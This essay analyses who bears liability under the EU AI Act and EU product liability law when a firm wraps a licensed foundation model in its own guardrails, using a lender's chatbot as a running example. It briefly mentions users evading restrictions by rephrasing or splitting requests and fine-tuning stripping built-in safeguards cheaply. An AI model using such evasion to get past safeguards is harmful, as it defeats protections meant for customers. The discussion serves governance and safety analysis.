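# Who Is Liable When a Firm Adds Its Own Safety Controls to Another Company's AI Model

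## The firms in the chain and what a safety layer does

A foundation model is a large AI model that its maker trains on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. Hacker and Holweg observe in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that building one makes no economic sense for most organisations, so a bank or clinic that wants a chatbot usually licenses a model. It writes instructions for the model, puts filters around it, arranges for staff to take over at certain points, and offers the result under its own name. If the chatbot injures a customer or costs a customer money, at least two companies have shaped what it did.

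### From the model's maker to the customer

The model provider makes the model and supplies it to others. The integrating firm builds a product on the model and adds its own controls. Often a cloud host between the two runs the model on its own servers. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "recipient" for the person who uses the product, or who bears the results without having had any part in producing them. Several integrating firms can work in one chain, in sequence or in parallel. Reed and colleagues call these firms deployers, whereas the EU AI Act uses that word for a business that uses an AI system in its work.

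Each firm in the chain lacks some of the knowledge needed to foresee harm. Model providers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrating firms adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, but Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, describe them as often smaller and less technically capable than the provider. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that a firm that modifies a model may lack the access or information to spot the risks it has created, while the provider cannot predict every modification. A model and a filter can also each pass their own tests but fail in combination, and nobody finds out until customers start using the product.

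Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how much a host can take over. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become available on Bedrock, with AWS's own identity controls and audit logs around every call. According to OpenAI's documentation, AWS manages access and billing for these models, and under the default data-retention setting it does not share the content of requests or responses with OpenAI. For some of these models, AWS's classifiers flag traffic, which AWS keeps for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The company that trained the model may therefore have no record of the conversation in which the harm occurred.

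One company can fill several of these roles. AWS also sells filters and advertises them for models that run on other companies' servers, so a lender could rent its model from one supplier and its filter from another. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* is a classifier for harmful text, cut down from one of Meta's Llama models, that licensees can run beside a model of their choice. A model provider that offers its own chatbot to the public is also an integrating firm. A lender that pays a software house to build its chatbot adds another firm to the chain. Still, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the ordinary case when a model is in use, in which the developer who trains the model, the firm that serves it and the user are different parties. Legal duties depend on a firm's role, but each law defines the roles differently. Under the AI Act, for example, a firm that puts its own name on an AI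 system can become its provider.

### Inside the model and around it

A commercial model normally comes with built-in safeguards, which are the safety training, filters and settings that the model provider supplies. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates the safeguards that developers train into a model's parameters from those that act on the running system from outside. Developers reward the model for answers that human raters prefer and train it to resist the tricks people use to extract forbidden answers. The integrating firm cannot redo that training, but it can add a safety layer, meaning all the controls it puts around the model without retraining it. A single control in the layer is a guardrail.

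Fine-tuning, unlike adding a safety layer, changes the model's parameters by training it further on new data. Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model by depth, from writing prompts and adjusting settings, through linking the model to a firm's own documents, to fine-tuning and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A safety layer is shallower than fine-tuning. This difference matters because fine-tuning can damage built-in safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, as Williams and colleagues point out. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards within the model, while those that the platform runs separately may persist.

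Even a firm that never retrains the model affects its output. Hacker and Holweg treat every output as the joint product of the model provider and the customiser, with the customiser's share growing as the changes go deeper. To trace a fault, they propose testing the base version of the model under standard conditions, if somebody has kept it. If the base version behaves well, investigators can reasonably attribute the fault to the customisation. However, these models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun without the fault proves little.

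### The guardrails one by one

The easiest guardrail to add is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the integrating firm places before every conversation. It can set the chatbot's tone and subject, for example by limiting it to budgeting and ruling out investment tips. But it cannot guarantee that the model will follow the instructions, because they reach the model as text and small changes of wording can shift the result. Hacker and Holweg cite work in which redundant words alone made a model's output markedly worse. Users can also get round a model's restrictions by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

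An input filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that classifies each customer message before the main model receives it. If the filter classes a message as unsafe, the customer gets a stock reply and the main model never receives the message. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters in front of medical chatbots. A small Llama Guard model blocked more than 98% of harmful questions, but also 6.4% of harmless clinical ones (64 questions). Another filter, ShieldGemma, blocked as many harmful questions and only 1.3% of the harmless ones. Blocking harmful questions also prevented the main model from giving a better refusal that fitted the question.

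An output classifier checks the model's draft answer. The advantage, as Meta explains, is that the model can answer a dangerous question safely, and the customer loses the answer only if it is unsafe. Such products can do more than block answers. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes tools that block banned topics and words, mask personal data, and check answers against logical rules, sometimes suggesting corrections. One of its examples is a banking application that blocks illegal investment advice. These classifiers still judge text against general categories, so they may miss an answer that is harmless to most customers but ruinous to one because of that customer's debts.

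Retrieval limits tie the chatbot to documents the firm has chosen, such as its own product terms, and an added check can flag answers that depart from them. These controls reduce made-up answers but don't catch errors in the documents themselves. Hacker and Holweg, for example, imagine a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and so endangers the workers who follow it.

Tool permissions determine which actions the software can trigger, such as looking up a balance or moving money. Bengio and colleagues rate this kind of confinement as effective, though it prevents the system from performing some tasks. Permissions don't restrict the advice a chatbot gives, so a chatbot without access to any account can still persuade a customer to empty one.

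Hand-over to a person is the only guardrail that brings in human judgement, and it depends on a trigger. If the trigger is a classifier that detects distress, staff never hear of the cases it misses. People who do step in tend to trust the system more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. Reed and colleagues leave it to the firm to counter this bias with training and procedures.

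Logging lets the firm find faults and later prove which part of the product failed, if someone has kept the text, but it doesn't prevent failures by itself. With AWS's approval, a Bedrock customer can choose a setting under which, according to OpenAI, AWS does not write inputs or outputs to lasting storage. A firm that chooses this setting for privacy has to keep its own record if it wants one.

### How often filters get it wrong

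Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, a classifier it released in April 2025, catches 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones when used as an output filter on English text. Meta measured these rates on its own test set and averaged them over thirteen categories of harm, including self-harm and specialised financial advice. At these rates, if a chatbot drafted 10,000 answers and 100 were harmful, the filter would stop 69 of the harmful answers, let 31 through, and block about 1,090 harmless ones.

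A firm can reduce one of those two kinds of error by tolerating more of the other. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call them under-moderation and over-moderation in *Lost in Moderation*, and found both in all five commercial moderation services they audited for hate speech. On the financial part of the *ExpGuard* (2026) test set, when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, the older Llama Guard 3 caught 67.3% of harmful answers and 48.3% of harmful questions.

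Results for customers in distress vary more. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of OpenAI's moderation filter on 900 simulated messages from people in a mental-health crisis and 900 ordinary ones. The filter missed 523 of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged one of the ordinary ones. On a second set of messages, which people had written about suicide and self-harm, it missed about 12% and wrongly flagged about 10%. Most of the researchers work for Verily, which makes a competing filter, and some of their crisis categories lay outside what OpenAI's filter covers. A published error rate describes one test set, so an integrating firm can learn its own rate only by testing on messages like those its customers send.

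A filter's misses do less damage if the model behaves well without it. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot that has a separate risk classifier. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the model itself had pointed the user to crisis help. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. The model was also built for mental health, so a general-purpose model might do worse. If a model's good behavior makes up for a poor filter, the firm may discover how poor the filter is only after the model changes.

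### Compensation, regulation and contract

A failure of this kind raises three questions, which can have different answers: who must compensate the victim, who answers to a regulator, and who ultimately bears the cost under the contracts between the firms. A regulator can order changes or impose fines even if nobody has suffered a loss.

Victims usually seek compensation on one of two grounds. Strict liability covers harm caused by a defective product, without proof that anyone was careless. Negligence covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. In many legal systems, it is harder to get compensation for pure economic loss, which is loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

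Contracts then move the cost between companies, often through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. The Llama 4 licence, which also covers Llama Guard 4, supplies the software "as is" and requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from its use. The licensee's customers have not agreed to these terms, so the terms alone cannot settle whom those customers may sue.

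### The lender's chatbot

A lender, for example, might offer its customers a money-help chatbot under its own name. It licenses the foundation model from a model provider and does not retrain it. The lender wrote the system prompt, runs its own filter on questions and answers, and has a rule for transferring distressed customers to staff. One customer, in debt and in distress, suffers psychological injury after a conversation with the chatbot. Another follows wrong advice and loses savings, which is a pure economic loss. There are four possible causes.

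- Failure A: the model writes harmful text and the lender's filter misses it. The built-in safeguards and the safety layer have both failed.
- Failure B: the lender's filter blocks or rewrites a correct warning. The model's own answer was sound. Since Llama Guard 4 counts specialised financial advice as a category of harm, a filter of that type could well remove a sensible warning about a risky investment.
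- Failure C: the model provider updates the model and the old filter stops working. The lender had tuned the filter to the phrasing of the earlier model, and the new one words its answers differently. Each part may still pass its own tests.
- Failure D: the lender switches off a built-in safeguard that the provider lets customers switch off. Adjustable safeguards are an ordinary feature of the market; AWS, for instance, lets customers set the strength of its filters for each category of harm.

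The customer would see much the same thing in every case, either a bad answer or no warning. Telling A from B requires a log of both the model's draft and the text that reached the customer. To establish C, the lender needs the date of the update and test results from before it. D shows up only in a history of the settings. The lender is best placed to keep most of these records.

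## When the EU AI Act treats the integrating firm as the provider

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of its duties fall on the provider. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. One firm can be both at once. An integrating firm's duties depend mainly on what it is the provider of, because the duties for an ordinary chatbot, a high-risk system and a foundation model are very different.

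### The chatbot and the model beneath it

The lender is a provider from the day it launches its money-help chatbot, because it built the chatbot, or paid a software house to build it, and offers it under its own name. It is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model. The Act calls a firm that integrates a model into an AI system a "downstream provider", and the company that trained the model keeps the duties of a model provider. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, uses a customer-facing chatbot as its example of integration without material modification.

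A firm can become a model provider by changing another company's model heavily enough. The Act does not define how heavily (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025), so the Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines in July 2025. According to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the test in the guidelines is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or commented on the series.

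Generality and capability are hard to measure, so the guidelines use computation as an indicator. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

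A safety layer never reaches that threshold. System prompts, retrieval limits and tool permissions involve no training. Training a filter uses computation on a separate, much smaller classifier and leaves the foundation model unchanged. Even fine-tuning the foundation model usually stays far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text (a word or part of a word). Running ten million tokens of customer conversations once through a model with a trillion parameters would then take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. According to CMS, a firm that did reach it would have duties only for its own modification, such as adding its new data sources to the original documentation.

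The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats them as valuable evidence of how regulators will probably read the Act. Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues warned that fine-tuning can damage built-in safeguards, and it can do so with very little computing. A firm that removed a model's safety training in this way would stay far below the computing threshold, and the Act would treat it as the provider of its own system only.

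As long as the lender's chatbot only helps customers with budgeting, provider status brings few obligations. The lender must make clear that customers are talking to a machine, support its staff in learning about AI, and avoid the practices that the Act prohibits outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine such practices, including harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Under Article 5, these vulnerabilities include those arising from a person's economic situation, so a chatbot that steered customers in debt towards expensive loans could fall under the ban. A single harmful answer that the filter missed, as in Failure A, probably would not, because the ban concerns systems that exploit a weakness and so materially distort what a person does.

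### Taking over somebody else's high-risk system

The Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The list in Annex III includes credit scoring and other systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. It does not include general advice about money. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also run a quality management system, show before launch that the product complies (the conformity assessment), and register the system in an EU database.

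Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces the provision as amended.

Under the own-name rule, the lender would become the provider if it bought a finished credit-scoring product and sold or used it under its own brand, even if it made no technical changes. The rule is "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so the lender and the vendor can agree that the vendor will meet them. The wording does not make clear whether such a contract also binds a regulator. The rule does not apply to the money-help chatbot because the chatbot is not high-risk, but the lender is still its provider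 under the general definition.

The rule on substantial modification also presupposes a high-risk system that is already on the market. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The purpose, data and functions all go beyond what the vendor assessed, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. A lender would run the same risk if it bought a credit-scoring product and began feeding it transcripts from the money-help chatbot. The chatbot itself cannot undergo a substantial modification, because nobody has ever had to assess its conformity and so there is no earlier assessment to compare it with.

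The rule on changes of purpose is the most likely of the three to apply to the lender's chatbot. It covers any system that is not yet high-risk, including general-purpose assistants. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants by their CVs. This use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not it altered the technology.

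Suppose the lender's chatbot has only explained how to plan a household budget, and the lender now starts using it to score credit applicants. The chatbot reads each applicant's messages and bank statements and gives loan officers a score. The model and the filters are the same, but the system is now high-risk. If a software house had been selling the chatbot under its own name, the lender was a deployer before the change and becomes the provider under Article 25. If the lender had offered the chatbot under the lender's own name from the start, it was already the provider and has given its own system a high-risk purpose, so Article 25 is not needed to make it the provider.

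In either case the lender carries the provider's duties, but the help it can expect differs. Where Article 25(1) applies, the company that first put the system on the market has to cooperate with the lender. If the lender built its own chatbot on a licensed model, the system has no earlier provider, so the lender must rely on the weaker rules for suppliers.

Uses that develop gradually are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a firm that gives all its employees a general assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and a few have it compare candidates, but people still do the ranking. It is unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose. A similar case for the lender would be a loan officer who reads the chatbot's summary of an applicant's past conversations before deciding. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment and pose no significant risk,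 if the provider documents why. A regulator can disagree. The exemption also never covers profiling of individuals, and a summary of someone's spending habits may well be profiling. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

The rule fits even less well when software acts on its own. If the chatbot has access to the loan system and starts sorting applicants as part of a wider task, nobody has decided on the new purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to such cases and wants the Commission to explain who is responsible.

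### When a changed guardrail is a substantial modification

Once the lender's scoring system is on the market as a high-risk system, later changes may require the lender to assess it again. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

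Guardrails can meet the second condition, because a firm partly relies on them to satisfy the requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish a typology of changes that may affect compliance. Its safeguards category would include reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds. Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but does not claim that every listed change is substantial. The effect on compliance depends on the guardrail. A lender that sends fewer borderline applications to a person has changed its human oversight. If a new filter blocks harmless messages more often when applicants write in a second language, the score may become less accurate for those applicants.

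Making a filter stricter may also count as a substantial modification. The AI Act took that concept from EU product safety law, and the Commission's Blue Guide, a notice on that law, treats a modified product as new under three conditions. The modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, it must create a different kind of hazard or a greater risk, and the firm must supply the product or put it into use. Merely tightening controls seems not to meet that test, but Article 3(23) only requires that compliance be "affected". Failure B, in which the filter removes a correct warning, also shows that blocking more text can cause harm.

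Whether a later change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on what the first one covered. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. The lender can document the range of filter settings it expects to use, test the system at both ends of that range, and later move within it without a new assessment. Schnurr regards the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, since a broader one takes more work but leaves fewer changes unforeseen.

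If the lender bought the scoring system, whether changing it makes the lender the provider depends on what the vendor's assessment covered. Schnurr considers a firm that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers a cut-off through the vendor's own configuration screen. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. The same is true of Failure D, in which the lender switches off a safeguard. The vendor's inclusion of a switch suggests that it foresaw the change, but does not prove that it assessed the system with the safeguard off.

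Failure C, in which a model update leaves the old filter ineffective, shows a gap in the definition of substantial modification. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The ward alarm now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and may work less well, although nobody has altered it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed.

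The lender's position is somewhat clearer than the hospital's because the lender is the provider of a single AI system that includes both the model and the filter. An update to the model changes the lender's own product, even if another company made the update. Whether the change is substantial again depends on whether the lender's assessment allowed for new model versions.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, although the Blue Guide lets a firm reuse tests on aspects that the change did not affect. The requirement gives firms some reason not to improve a mediocre filter. Schnurr recommends exempting routine updates, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small changes have together become substantial. The exemption would also save CERRE's member companies a good deal of work, but the concern about discouraging improvements is reasonable.

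The Commission has not yet answered these questions. Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on responsibilities in the value chain and on substantial modification, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* page shows, and the July 2026 amendments added the duties of deployers to that list. The Commission promised guidelines on the value chain and substantial modification in a statement reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that it planned to produce its guidelines during 2026. In June 2026 Schnurr still described them as forthcoming, and by early December neither set seems to have appeared. The Commission has published only a draft on the separate question of which systems are high-risk. Until there is more, Schnurr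 suggests the EU's guidance on software in medical devices, which combines worked examples with a flowchart, as a model.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give refusal training, runtime guardrails and content filters as examples. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The system's provider has this duty, so a firm that offers an image generator built on another company's model has to make sure that the safeguards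 work.

### What the model provider owes the integrating firm

The lender cannot show that its scoring system is accurate and robust without knowing something about the model inside it. Article 53 entitles every integrating firm to a minimum of information, whether or not its product is high-risk. The model provider must write documentation for firms that want to integrate the model, keep it up to date, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations. Under Annex XII, the documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Annex XII does not expressly require error rates for the built-in safeguards or advance notice of updates, which would help a lender avoid Failure C.

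This duty has been enforceable since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

Article 25(2) goes further, but only where a firm has taken over somebody else's AI system in one of the ways described above. The initial provider then ceases to be the provider of that particular system. In exchange it has to cooperate closely with the new one. The July 2026 amendments spelled out what this includes:

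- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For a lender this is much more useful than the Article 53 documentation. A software house that knew its distress classifier often missed indirect phrasing would have to disclose that weakness. However, Article 25(2) applies to the initial provider of an AI system, and the model provider often supplies only a model. A company that makes both, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT, can fall under the rule when a customer repurposes the chat system, but one that supplies only the model to the lender's software house probably does not.

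Article 25(4) covers these other suppliers. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 text expressly names AI models. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence need no agreement, but this exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. A lender may therefore have no right to information about a free open-source filter it relies on, but it does have that right for a freely downloadable foundation model.

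The Act does not specify how much information the supplier must share. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees an advantage in this lack of detail because companies can adapt the agreement to their circumstances. But suppliers that find the duty too uncertain may refuse to serve high-risk customers, including in medicine, where the loss to society could be large. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but the firms draft the agreements themselves.

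Long supply chains make the agreement harder to reach. A lender that rents its model through a cloud host has a contract with the host but often none with the company that trained the model. Schnurr notes that a firm in the middle of the chain may lack full information about the model. The host can then promise the lender only what it knows. Agreements are harder still to reach with the operators of tools that the chatbot calls while it is running, such as a search engine, because those operators may not know that a high-risk system is using their tools.

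Under Article 25(2), an initial provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The provider of a general chat system could, for example, rule out credit scoring in its terms of use. A lender that uses the system for credit scoring anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system and cannot demand documentation or test access under that paragraph. Because the exclusion is easy to make, it may also affect how much the initial provider spends on making its system safe for these uses.

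The Act does not specify what form the restriction must take. Schnurr asks where it must appear and whether the company must back it up with technical barriers. A company that sells access to thousands of customers can hardly check what each of them does, and the Act does not appear to require customers to tell the initial provider about a new purpose. A chatbot maker could therefore lose its role as provider without knowing it.

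This exit is also clumsily worded. It provides that "this paragraph" shall not apply, which, read literally, would also cancel the sentence that releases the initial provider from its role. The rest of the clause refers only to the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, and Schnurr reads the exit as covering only that duty. This narrower reading makes better sense, because under the literal one a company that had forbidden high-risk use would remain responsible for it, while one that had allowed it would be released.

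Article 25(4) contains no such exception. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk use must still sign an agreement if its system becomes a component of a high-risk product, but the text alone requires it to. In practice, a supplier that prohibits credit scoring is unlikely to sign an agreement that helps a customer do it, and without the agreement the lender cannot lawfully run its scoring system. The lender's safest course is to get the agreement before changing the chatbot's purpose.

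### Dates, deployers and fines

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said this was partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

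A lender that starts scoring applicants before December 2027 may gain more time. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the uncertainty about whether guardrails count as a substantial modification applies here too. Suppose the lender starts scoring in March 2027 and the model provider withdraws that model version a year later. If the move to a new model counts as a significant change, the lender must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Commercial models rarely stay on sale for long, so the grace period will probably be short for systems that run on them.

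A lender that uses another company's scoring system without rebranding or changing it is only a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties. The lender must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and make sure the data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and it must report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. Deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use.

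Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. A lender that runs its own scoring system has the duties of both deployer and provider, and providers must build in the logging, so the lender can't rely on a cloud host that deletes every conversation. A financial institution fulfils its duty to monitor the system by complying with the governance rules of financial services law, and it keeps the logs as part of the records those rules already require.

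The July 2026 amendments also changed which breaches carry a fine. Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties it lists. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The list originally left out the duties in Article 25, although member states could already penalise any infringement under their own rules. Article 101 sets the same maximum for model providers.

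| Duty | Who owes it | Applies to credit scoring from | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for integrating firms (Article 53) | Model provider | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Article 101 |
| High-risk requirements (Article 16) | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | Article 99(4) |
| Cooperation with a new provider (Article 25(2)) | Initial provider of the system | 2 December 2027 | Article 99(4), since the July 2026 amendments |
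| Written agreement (Article 25(4)) | Provider of the high-risk system and its supplier | 2 December 2027 | Article 99(4), since the July 2026 amendments |
| Proper use, oversight and logs (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | Article 99(4) |

The new entry on Article 25 covers "providers and operators". A company that makes a foundation model is a provider, so it can be fined if no agreement exists. A supplier of ordinary software or data may be neither under the Act's definitions. If so, the lender could be fined for a missing agreement, but its data supplier could not.

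Which regulator can impose a fine depends on whether the model and the application come from the same corporate group. The AI Office supervises most systems where they do, and can fine the group for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. When a lender builds a chatbot on another company's model, national authorities supervise the chatbot. For high-risk systems at regulated financial institutions, that normally means the financial supervisor.

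### Duties without damages

A customer harmed by the chatbot cannot sue for compensation under the AI Act, even if the lender or the model provider has breached it. The Act is part of EU product safety law, which sets out what companies must do before and after they put a product on the market and leaves enforcement to public authorities. Its recitals leave compensation to existing law, in particular the EU's rules on defective products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended text, shows that Article 2(9) also leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unchanged.

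In 2022 the Commission tried to address part of the problem by proposing a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The July 2026 amendments did not fill the gap. For the new ban on sexual images, the recitals only preserve existing remedies under national law.

The Act gives individuals a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and, in some cases, a right to an explanation. A person who is refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reprints the consolidated text, shows that the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Neither right would help the customer who lost savings on the money-help chatbot's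 advice to recover them, since even a successful complaint brings no compensation and fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. The customer has to sue under another law, where a breach of the Act can serve as evidence that the product was defective.

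## Strict liability for defective software in the EU

The customer who suffers psychological injury after talking to the lender's chatbot may have a claim under EU product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, requires member states to make the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of damage, even if the manufacturer took every care. The new rules apply to products that a company first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

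If the lender launched its chatbot in 2025, before the new rules start to apply, the old rules govern it until someone substantially modifies it, at which point it counts as a new product. The transitional rules do not address new products with older components. If the lender instead launches in 2027 on a foundation model from mid-2026, the new rules cover the chatbot, but it is uncertain which directive governs the model provider's liability.

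### Software as a product

The 1985 directive did not make clear whether software was a product. The new definition expressly includes software, and according to the recitals it is a product however it is supplied, including on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. The lender's chatbot is therefore a product even though customers do not install it, and even if the lender offers it free of charge.

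Information, however, is not a product, and the recitals give the content of media files and e-books as examples. The lender would probably fail if it argued that a harmful answer is only information, like a bad chapter in a self-help book. The recitals list AI systems as software and state that software can cause damage through its execution, and a chatbot composes each answer by running. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is also liable for the resulting harm. The lender has a better argument if the chatbot merely quotes an outdated document word for word, because the error is then in the content of a file.

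The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the lender builds a free, open-source filter written by volunteers into its chatbot, the injured customer can claim from the lender but not from the volunteers. A supplier acts commercially if it charges a price, or if it takes personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Models and filters that large companies let anyone download are harder to classify, because their licences may be too restrictive to count as open source and the companies may have commercial reasons for giving them away.

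### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has somebody else design or make it, or puts their own name on it and so presents themselves as its maker. The lender is a manufacturer whether its own staff or a software house built the chatbot. If a vendor built a finished chatbot and the lender put its name on it, both are manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, which matters for lenders that write their own filters.

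A component is any item, tangible or not, integrated into a product or connected with it. The filter is a component, and so is the foundation model, even when it runs on the provider's servers. Under Article 8, the manufacturer of the finished product is liable for damage from any defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the defective component made the finished product defective. An injured customer can therefore claim directly from the model provider without having a contract with it, but only if the model itself was defective.

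When a model provider is based outside the EU, as many are, the customer can also claim from the importer or from the provider's authorised representative in the EU. The recitals refer to representatives that companies appoint under other EU laws, such as those on product safety. The AI Act requires most foreign model providers to appoint one, so the customer may well find somebody in Europe to sue over a defective model.

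A cloud host that only resells access to the model is probably a distributor. The customer can hold a distributor liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. A host that puts its own brand on the model is liable as a manufacturer.

### Control after launch

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence rarely helps a company that hosts its own software, because a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by its software and updates. It is also liable for defects caused by the lack of an update needed for safety, even though the directive doesn't oblige it to publish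 updates.

The lender's control also covers other companies' components and updates if the lender authorises or consents to them. The lender is then liable for them as if they were its own. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A budgeting app that a customer chooses to link to the chatbot is therefore probably outside the lender's control. The foundation model is well within it, because the lender chose the model and built the chatbot on it.

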